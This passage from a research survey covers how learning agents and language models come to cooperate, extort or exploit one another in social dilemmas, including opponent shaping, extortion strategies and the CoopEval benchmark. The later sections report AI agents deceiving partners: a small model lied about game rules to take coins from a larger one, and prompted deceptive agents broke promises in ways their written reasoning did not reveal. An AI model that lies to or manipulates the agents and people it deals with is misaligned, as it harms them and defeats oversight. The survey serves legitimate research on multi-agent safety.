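The lenient agent does well with other lenient agents, but the exploiter guessed its cutoff correctly and took advantage of it. The strict agent punishes the exploiter heavily but also punishes some cooperators by mistake. In the only equilibrium among the options tested, one side used the lenient cutoff 88% of the time and the strict one 12%, while the other used the strict agent 88% of the time and the exploiter 12%. Their average payoffs were 1.77 and 1.92. As with generous tit-for-tat, unpredictability makes leniency harder to exploit.

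Most of the damage came early, and by the last ten episodes every combination had reached mutual cooperation, including those with an exploiter. The more serious limitation is that each agent has to know the other's reward function, and Clifton and Riché point out that an agent could gain by misrepresenting its own. The agents also need to agree on a welfare function beforehand, which is harder when different functions favour different sides.

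### Rewarding an agent for returning help and harm

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces Reciprocators, ordinary reinforcement learners that get an extra reward for returning whatever benefit or harm their partner has done them. They need neither ready-made policies nor a test of the partner's learning rule.

A Reciprocator first estimates each agent's influence on the other, which is how much an agent's action changed the other's expected return compared with what that agent does on average. It then keeps a balance, adding the partner's influence on it and subtracting its own influence on the partner. The extra reward for a move is the current balance multiplied by that move's influence on the partner.

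Suppose each agent in the running game cooperates half the time on average, and only effects in the current round count. Cooperating then has an influence of +1 on the other agent, and defecting has an influence of −1. If A cooperates and B defects, A's balance falls from 0 to −2. In the next round, A gets an extra reward of 2 for defecting and a penalty of 2 for cooperating. If A then defects while B cooperates, the balance returns to 0, and A has no further motive to punish.

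Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents learned from exact expected payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2, and mutual defection gave each 1. Two naive learners averaged 1.02 each. When a Reciprocator played a naive learner, the Reciprocator averaged 1.97 and the naive learner 1.94. Against MFOS, a learning-aware method that trains over many of its partner's training runs, a Reciprocator averaged 1.94 to MFOS's 2.02, while a naive learner averaged 1.12 to MFOS's 2.35.

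In Coins, a naive learner trained with a Reciprocator collected a larger share of its own coins than one trained with MFOS. Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. The published figure for LOLA, another learning-aware method, is about 2 when LOLA has to model its partner from observed behaviour.

In sampled games of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation between a Reciprocator and a naive learner rose and fell in cycles. Once the naive learner cooperated reliably, the Reciprocator came to expect it. A fully expected move has no measured influence, so the Reciprocator's extra reward faded and it began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more often, which brought the extra reward back and restored cooperation for a while.

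The method also assumes that each agent sees the other's rewards and the full state of the game. Its results depend on the weight given to the extra reward relative to the ordinary one, which Zhou and colleagues set by hand. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen weight could lead the agent to sacrifice long-term influence over its partner for immediate gains.

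## Training self-interested learners that restrain one another

Reciprocators return help and harm because Zhou and colleagues reward them for it. Training each agent only on its own payoffs can also produce reciprocal constraint, where each agent holds back from exploiting the other because of how the other would respond, but it usually produces mutual defection.

### Why selfish training usually ends in defection

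As in a single round, an agent A that ignores history loses 1 point for each unit it adds to its probability of cooperating, whatever its partner B does. Selfish training therefore lowers A's probability to zero, and the same happens to B. Each agent loses 2 points for each unit by which the other's probability falls, but neither can prevent this by changing its own.

The slope changes if B responds to A's moves. Let r be B's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely B is to cooperate after A cooperates than after A defects. Cooperating still costs A 1 point immediately, but it now raises A's expected payoff in the next round by 2r. The slope is therefore proportional to

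−1 + 2δr.

A learns to cooperate only if B's responsiveness, r, is above 1/(2δ), which is 0.56 at δ = 0.9. Tit-for-tat has a responsiveness of 1, so a naive learner can learn to cooperate with it. Two untrained agents are unlikely to start out responsive enough. If B's two cooperation probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds 0.56 only about 10% of the time. Once both agents mostly defect, they get little practice at responding to cooperation.

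Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, confirmed this with naive learners that could remember the previous round and calculate their slopes exactly. Starting from random policies, the learners ended up defecting with high probability and averaged about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection in that version of the game.

### How LOLA changes the update

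Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, has an agent maximise the payoff it would get after its partner's next learning step. Let a be one of A's adjustable parameters and b one of B's, and let V_A and V_B be the two agents' expected payoffs. A naive learner changes a by λ ∂V_A/∂a, where λ is its step size. A LOLA agent changes it by

λ ∂V_A/∂a + λη (∂V_A/∂b)(∂²V_B/∂a∂b),

where η is the step size it assumes B will use. In the extra term, the first factor is how much A gains when b rises. The second is how much raising a increases the slope that B will follow when it adjusts b. The term therefore favours changes that make B learn something useful to A. If B has many parameters, A adds up one such term for each.

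In a single round of the running game the extra term is zero, because B's slope is −1 whatever A does. In repeated play, suppose B cooperates with probability q, while A cooperates with probability c plus an extra r if B has just cooperated. The average payoffs per round are

V_A = 1 − c − δrq + 2q

V_B = 1 − q + 2c + 2δrq.

A naive learner would lower r, since rewarding B's cooperation costs A δq per unit of r. A LOLA agent also counts the effect on B's learning. Raising r by one unit increases B's slope by 2δ, and each unit of extra cooperation from B is worth 2 − δr to A. A's total change in r is λδ times

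−q + 2η(2 − δr).

If r starts at zero and B cooperates half the time, A becomes more responsive as long as η is above 1/8. Once r passes 0.56 at δ = 0.9, B's own selfish training makes it cooperate. A learns to reciprocate without being rewarded for it, but only because it assumes that B learns fast enough.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents 50 times, and the agents mostly learned something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers had not built this strategy in, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it surprised them. An agent gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA, but it gained nothing more by using more elaborate updates to exploit a LOLA partner.

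LOLA requires B's payoffs and either B's parameters or a model of B's policy fitted to its actions. It models only one learning step ahead, and it assumes B is a naive learner, which is false whenever B also uses LOLA. The second derivatives are also hard to estimate from sampled games and impractical to compute for a model with billions of parameters.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Research on opponent shaping, or influencing how a partner learns, then went in two directions. Stable Opponent Shaping, COLA and POLA refined LOLA's formula. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS (2022), replaced the formula with a longer game in which each step is a whole episode and the partner learns between steps. An agent that maximises its total reward over many episodes can learn to influence the partner's learning without calculating the partner's updates. SHAPER (2024) simplified this design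 to a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

Advantage Alignment keeps an explicit formula but avoids second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much more the agent earns after taking it than it would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Let a_t be the agent's own advantage in round t and b_t its partner's. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give the Advantage Alignment weight, which replaces a_t, as

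a_t + βδb_t(δa_{t−1} + δ²a_{t−2} + …).

The bracket measures how well recent rounds have gone for the agent. Training favours actions that help the partner when the bracket is positive and actions that hurt the partner when it is negative. The constant β sets the strength of this effect.

The formula produces tit-for-tat in the running game. If both agents cooperate half the time on average, each expects 1.5 per round. Based on the current round's payoffs alone, cooperating then has an average advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner, and defecting has +0.5 and −1. The table uses β = 2 and δ = 0.9 and looks back one round.

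| Previous round (own move first) | Own advantage then | Weight on cooperating now | Weight on defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1.5 | −2.93 | 2.93 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1.5 | 1.93 | −1.93 |
| Defect, defect | −0.5 | −1.31 | 1.31 |

Training makes cooperation more likely after the partner has cooperated and less likely after it has defected. A β below about 1.2 would not be enough, because the weight on cooperating after mutual cooperation would be negative.

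With more than two agents, the formula has one extra term for each partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than the ordinary reinforcement learners tested. However, the researchers had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation before the economy became a social dilemma.

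### Extortion

An agent that can influence its partner's learning need not aim for an equal split of the gains. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortionist uses this to make cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share.

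Suppose A uses the following strategy in a very long version of the running game.

| Previous round (A's move first) | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.8 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 0 |

If B always cooperates, only the first and third rows matter. A's long-run cooperation rate x then satisfies x = 0.8x + 0.5(1 − x), so x = 5/7. A earns 2 in five rounds out of seven and 3 in the other two, for an average of 2.29. B earns 2 in the same five rounds and nothing in the other two, for an average of 1.43.

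If B instead cooperates with probability q in every round, A cooperates 5q/7 of the time. Their average payoffs are then

A: 1 + 1.29q

B: 1 + 0.43q.

B gains whenever it cooperates more, so a naive learner will keep raising q until it always cooperates. A gains three times as much from each increase. This ratio, called the extortion factor, is the same whatever strategy B uses, so B cannot improve its share. According to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, tit-for-tat is the case where the factor is 1.

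People give in to extortion under some conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against computer programs using either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew their partner was a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones, and over half of them averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

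### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

Two agents that both use the strategy above end up defecting forever and earn 1 each. Each enforces a gain three times the other's, and both conditions can hold only if neither agent gains anything.

Either agent could get a higher payoff by conceding a little. Suppose an agent changes only its response to mutual defection, cooperating with probability 0.1 instead of never. The table gives the long-run payoffs, with A's first.

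| | B never cooperates after mutual defection | B does so 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **A never cooperates after mutual defection** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.27, 1.09 |
| **A does so 10% of the time** | 1.09, 1.27 | 1.28, 1.28 |

Both agents are now learners, and each one's extortion rewards the other for cooperating. Each earns more by giving way, whatever the other does, so selfish training pushes both towards cooperation, at least from this starting point.

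In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) build on this effect to explain in three steps how agents learn to cooperate. Each payoff in their game is 1 lower than in the running game.

1. A learning-aware agent trained with naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting.
2. When two agents that have learned extortion train against each other, both become cooperative.
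3. A mixed group supplies both pressures at once. Naive learners give the learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting unconditionally, and the other learning-aware agents turn their extortion into cooperation.

The third step explains why learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection when Meulemans and colleagues trained them only with one another. None of the agents could watch a partner learn, so they could not discover that conditional cooperation would change a partner's behaviour. When naive learners joined the group, mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium.

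The account also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking naive learning steps from the partner's current policy. With only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape its partner, and the two agents learn to cooperate. After 20 steps, the simulated partner has become an ordinary naive learner, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little. Adding back the pressure to respond to the partner's actual policy improved their results.

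The researchers tested the idea without access to a partner's parameters by training networks that could remember many episodes. The networks extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, although they weren't told which kind of partner they had. The same pattern appeared in a two-player version of Cleanup, where each agent could also "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but shared it more evenly among themselves.

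Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found similar behaviour in an agent whose learning rule was itself learned through training. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, a naive partner cooperated 92.9% of the time and the agent only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the start, the naive partner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The partner's cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over the matches. Two copies of the agent reached 99.8% mutual cooperation in their final rounds.

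The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence about selfish training than the exploitation of naive learners is. When copies trained together, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of the two payoffs, which removed the conflict between them. In Coins, their method behaved like an ordinary learner and did no shaping.

### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

In the mixed groups, one kind of agent learned quickly while the other watched it learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether ordinary training could produce the same result if each agent played both roles. An agent learns quickly in context when it works out its partner's strategy during a game and adjusts to it. Training changes the same agent's weights much more slowly, over many games. An agent that adapts in context might therefore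 be open to extortion, as a naive learner is, while agents learn to extort it through the slower training.

Each game had 100 rounds and used the payoffs from Meulemans and colleagues' experiments. A learning agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was a set of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told who its partner was, so it had to infer the partner's strategy from the partner's moves.

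The researchers tried two training algorithms, each with ten random seeds:

- A2C is a standard method that strengthens actions that lead to better results than expected. Each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings.
- Predictive Policy Improvement, a new method, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move and favours the moves with better results. It then retrains the network on the games it has played. The network starts with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

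Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the training setup at a time. When the agents trained only with another learning agent, they ended up defecting. They also ended up defecting when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start which kind of partner it had and, if the partner was fixed, its five probabilities. An agent with this information can choose a good reply without observing its partner's moves, so it doesn't need to learn to adapt during a game.

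Separate experiments tested each step of the explanation. An agent trained only with fixed strategies learned to find a good reply within a single game. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion. Adding 1 to the payoffs to match the running game gives the new agent about 1.9 per round when both agents had trained with the predictive method and about 2.25 when both had trained with A2C. The researchers then trained two agents that had learned extortion against each other. Pairs using the predictive method moved to cooperation, both within games and over the course of training. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the seed.

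This is good evidence that a mixture of partners can lead selfish learners to cooperate in this game. The step from mutual extortion to cooperation is less certain for A2C, even though A2C agents cooperated in the full experiment. Weis and colleagues searched for good A2C settings in each experiment and reported the best, so other settings might not work as well. When they removed the fixed strategies, they also replaced the predictive method's initial data with games of random moves, so either change could have affected that method's result. For A2C they changed only the partners, and its agents still ended up defecting.

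### What this small game leaves open

Every move in the experiment was clearly either cooperation or defection, and both agents saw it correctly. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes how cooperation can collapse when moves sometimes go wrong and both agents try to infer each other's intentions. One agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, and the other correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates in turn. The damage was temporary when the partner played tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player has no beliefs that an accident could change. Agents that infer intentions may therefore need some of the forgiveness that designers build into hand-made reciprocal strategies.

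The game's fixed length is another concern, because purely selfish agents who know which round is last should in theory defect from the start. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to act as if the game were endless. A more capable agent might notice when the end is near and learn to defect at that point, and its partners could then learn to defect slightly earlier.

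The agents mostly defected when they recognised that a partner's strategy was unlike tit-for-tat, and they did not become generally cooperative. Their restraint depends on the partner's ability to respond, so a partner that always cooperates would have little protection.

Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, because they train on varied material and already adapt in context. The experiment cannot establish this, because it used networks with 128 memory units and played half of all games with partners chosen to make in-context inference useful. Text written by many people is varied in a different sense, and training on it may not reward a model for inferring a partner's strategy and finding the best reply.

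### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested shaping on a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Two copies of the model, a naive learner and a shaper, played games of 20 rounds, choosing each move with a single word. The naive learner's weights changed after every game, while the shaper's changed only after five games, so the shaper's training reflected how its earlier moves had affected its partner's learning. The shaper's prompt also listed how often each outcome had occurred.

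| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, where the shaper did best if both agents cooperated, shaping helped both. In the prisoner's dilemma, it badly hurt the partner. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that still kept its partner cooperating, and finally cut back further. The partner's training left it with a policy that earned a tenth of what it could have earned by always defecting, and it did not learn a better one. This is worse for the partner than the extortion strategy described earlier, under which a partner never loses by cooperating.

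Garcia Segura and colleagues also produced mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most when both cooperated. The shaper's naive partner then averaged 2.86. The experiment shows that a shaper with cooperative aims can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but it provides little evidence about what two selfish shapers would do.

Piche and colleagues studied this second question with larger models and three tasks, each lasting ten rounds:

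- a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that models would be less likely to recognise it
- a division of hats, books and balls, in which each player knows how much both value every item and submits a claim without talking
- Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins after exchanging one message each

In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If the players claim more coins than there are, they split the coins in proportion to their claims. Two players who always claim everything therefore average 27.5 points, but they could average 50 by telling the truth about their hands and letting the winner take all the coins.

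Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were fairly cooperative before training but not after. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then claim every coin.

The researchers then used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Agents sometimes played against earlier versions of themselves, which kept their partners varied. The table shows average payoffs per round over eight seeds, with the first-named agent's payoff first.

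| Pairing | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| A cooperator and a greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents captured much of the available gain with each other and lost little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, though less than greedy agents did. Without the extra term, training led back to greed in every task, even with earlier versions of the agent as partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from 2.96 to 1.0. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation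 in the other two tasks.

A further test trained a selfish learner against a fixed partner. When the partner was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the learner, a much smaller Qwen model, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its methods was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. When the partner was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

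The method is promising but not yet dependable. With two of the eight training seeds, the agents still became greedy, and the method failed completely on another model, Olmo 3, with the settings the researchers had used for Qwen. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the original small-network version of Advantage Alignment for their tournament, but left it out because their reproduction failed their checks. The method also requires each agent's training algorithm to have access to the other agent's advantages, which depend on that agent's rewards. Companies that train competing agents separately may not agree to share this information.

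A newer approach is to influence a partner's beliefs instead of its parameters or rewards. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports improvements in controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles, the method's performance depended heavily on how well the agent estimated values and how strongly it weighted the shaping term.

### Restraint when agents can choose partners

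Naive learners can also learn restraint if others can see how they behave and choose partners accordingly. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied how little the agents need to see. They simulated 30 Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each round, every agent chose a partner, which could not refuse. Each agent based both this choice and its move in the game on the last action it had seen from each of the others.

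When agents knew only what others had done to them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when both the chosen agent and the one that chose it learned about partner selection from the game. When each game also had one randomly selected observer, mutual cooperation rose above 90% after about 17,000 episodes and stayed there, averaged over 20 simulations.

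The observers made it safer to try new partners. An agent that relied only on its own experience selected about 1.5 different partners per episode and could be surprised when one of them changed its strategy. With observers, it selected more than four. Tit-for-tat players could then find one another and the unconditional cooperators, while defectors met more partners that would not cooperate with them. Most of the population eventually learned tit-for-tat.

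When agents explored five times as often, more of them became unconditional cooperators, which gave defectors more partners to exploit and kept mutual cooperation below 80%. Larger populations needed more observation. With 50 agents and one observer per game, mutual cooperation was about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

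## Testing whether cooperation survives other partners and selection

An agent can cooperate reliably with the partners it trained with and still fail with strangers. In an open market, it will meet agents from other developers, some of which will try to exploit it, and users will tend to copy whichever agents earn the most. To test whether cooperation survives these conditions, researchers should first observe the agents without the mechanism that supposedly produces it. They can then pair each agent with copies of itself, other agents, exploiters and liars, and finally let the agents that earn more become a larger share of the population.

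### The baseline without a mechanism

If agents already cooperate when nothing rewards them for it, a researcher cannot attribute their later cooperation to a mechanism. Agents therefore fail this stage if they cooperate without a reward, and a partner could also exploit that cooperation.

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, includes such a baseline. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas:

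- The prisoner's dilemma has the running game's payoffs.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and both receive the lower price. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gains an extra $2 and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
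- In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pool, which grows by half before they split it equally.

The five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time. The six models' average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation.

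Earlier work had linked this kind of selfishness to reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o1, and found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games. But in CoopEval, Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that do not reason before answering. In any case, the researchers' instructions called for defecting in a single round.

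### Copies of the same agent

An agent fails in self-play if it cannot keep cooperating with a copy of itself, for example because the two cannot recover from a mistake. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of the small model Gemma 3 12B play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which chance reversed 10% of moves. In one game without messages, the agents fell into alternating retaliation. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to return to cooperation, and both defected until the end. In a similar game with messages, one agent said after cooperation had faltered that it hoped they could both cooperate, and they did so for most of the remaining rounds.

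Cooperation between copies of an agent is weak evidence that it will cooperate with other partners, because copies share the same habits and interpret each other's moves in the same way. Similarity can also cause failures that a test of one agent would miss. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the better road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged journeys of less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents wasted more capacity when all nine received the same number in their prompts than when each received a different one.

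### Six models playing each other

Cross-play replaces the copies with other agents. An agent fails if it does much worse with them than with copies of itself, or if it does well only at their expense. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of their six models three times under each mechanism except reputation, which requires changing partners. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the previous three rounds. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, instead of ending the game at random.

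The table converts their average payoffs for each game to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
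| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in all four games, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the other two, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round even though they would meet the same partners again. The public goods game has a further difficulty, because a player that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player.

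A high average can also hide an uneven split. Under contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to its partners.

### Reputation with changing partners

Under a reputation system, an agent meets a new partner each round and sees a record of what that partner did to others. A defector then loses the cooperation of future partners instead of just one. If everyone can see the whole record and refuses to cooperate with known defectors, the minimum δ in the running game is 1/2, as it is for grim trigger.

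A defection on an agent's record may have been a justified punishment. Suppose A defects on a known exploiter, and C sees only that A defected. If C punishes A, the next agent may punish C, and cooperation breaks down even though only the exploiter did anything wrong. A rule called "standing" avoids this by starting every agent in good standing, which it loses only by defecting on a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect on the rest. To apply this rule, an agent needs to know the standing of its partner's earlier partners, which depends on how they treated their own earlier partners.

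Tewolde and colleagues tested two versions of a reputation mechanism, one that showed only the partner's own record and another that added the records of earlier partners. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23 with the added records, although the extra information should have helped. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and they defected 80–100% of the time on partners that had just defected. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of cases, far more than under the other mechanisms.

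In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that long histories may become clutter, and that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret them. Labelling agents as in good or bad standing might therefore work better. The results are evidence against showing models raw histories, but not against reputation in general.

### Partners trained to exploit

None of CoopEval's six models had been trained specifically to exploit the others. Piche and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they trained a selfish learner against an agent whose behaviour was fixed. In the running game, the agent fails this test if the learner ends up averaging more than 2 points per round. Tit-for-two-tats would fail, for example, because a learner could discover that it scores more by defecting every other round.

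A successful exploit is more conclusive than a failed search for one. The learner that deceived GPT-OSS-120B proved that model vulnerable. The learner that tried to exploit the Advantage Alignment agent found no way to do so, but it may have been too weak or trained too briefly. The learner also has to train after the agent's behaviour is fixed, since one trained against an earlier version may miss the new version's weaknesses.

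### False signals

Researchers can test a signal by giving it to an agent that does not intend to cooperate. The signal fails if that agent earns more with it than without it. Similarity scores based on random noise would fail this test, because some models cooperated in response to them.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave Gemma three different personalities. "Neutral" agents maximised their payoff, "benevolent" agents refrained from exploiting others, and "deceptive" agents had instructions to mislead. After promising to cooperate, the deceptive agents defected 84% of the time, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and never for benevolent ones. A classifier trained on the wording of the deceptive agents' private reasoning could not tell broken promises from sincere ones. A classifier trained on the network's internal activity separated them perfectly, though only 25 of the 1,261 promises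 it sorted were sincere.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents more than deceivers. Neutral agents became more forgiving, and their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. An agent that met a deceiver could stop cooperating with it.

In a four-player public goods game, messages helped the deceiver. Players could either harvest apples for themselves or do cleaning work that benefited everyone.

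| Group | Deceiver's payoff without messages | With messages | Each other player's payoff without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceiver, three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| One deceiver, three neutral agents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The group's total payoff rose in both cases, so a researcher who measured only the total would have concluded that communication helped. The other players could not exclude the deceiver from the benefits of their cleaning. The experiment shows what a liar can gain, but it used one small model that was told to deceive, so it does not show how often agents will lie.

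### Selection for higher earners

Even if most agents cooperate today, users may replace them with agents that earn more. Researchers model this with replicator dynamics, in which a type of agent spreads if it earns more than the population average and declines if it earns less. If x_i is the share of type i, then

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (payoff of type i − average payoff).

In a population where a share x cooperates and the rest defect, random pairs play one round of the running game. Defectors always earn 1 point more than cooperators, so cooperators die out.

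Now suppose the pairs play repeatedly at δ = 0.8 and the cooperators use grim trigger. Under the total payoffs worked out earlier for this case, cooperators average 4 + 6x and defectors 5 + 2x, so cooperators spread if they start above a quarter of the population and die out if they start below it. With a mediator that defects for anyone who delegates alone, delegating earns 1 + x and defecting directly earns 1, so delegating agents spread from any starting share.

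Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of selection for each game and mechanism except reputation, which they could not test this way because its results depend on the whole mix of partners.

| Mechanism | Average score before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

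Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. It averaged 0.72 points in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 point it could have secured by defecting. With a mechanism, the models that cooperated well with each other spread. A high initial payoff did not always predict which models would do well later. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff among the original six models but finished second from last as the population changed.

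These results show that cooperation can be profitable enough to spread, but the test allowed selection only among six existing models. No new strategy could appear, so whether a specialised exploiter could invade the final population remains untested. The starting mix may also matter, because cooperators in repeated games die out if their initial share is below a threshold.

An exploiter can score higher than its partners and still become less common under selection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the payoffs below, which are averages per round for the agent in each row. The last column is for a population with equal shares of the three types.

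| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.97 |

A deceptive agent earns more than its neutral partner when they meet, 1.69 against 1.55, but selection makes deceptive agents less common because neutral and benevolent agents earn much more with each other. Selection doesn't necessarily raise everyone's payoff. By these figures, benevolent agents would gradually replace neutral ones, even though a fully benevolent population earns less than a fully neutral one, 1.90 against 2.33. The benevolent agents' initial advantage is only 0.01, which is too small to be sure of. When the researchers resampled their games, a fully benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples.

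Replicator dynamics also leaves out chance. In this model, multiplying every payoff by ten would not change which types survive. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports calculations in which scaling up payoffs strengthens selection and helps defectors invade when the population is finite and agents imitate one another somewhat randomly.

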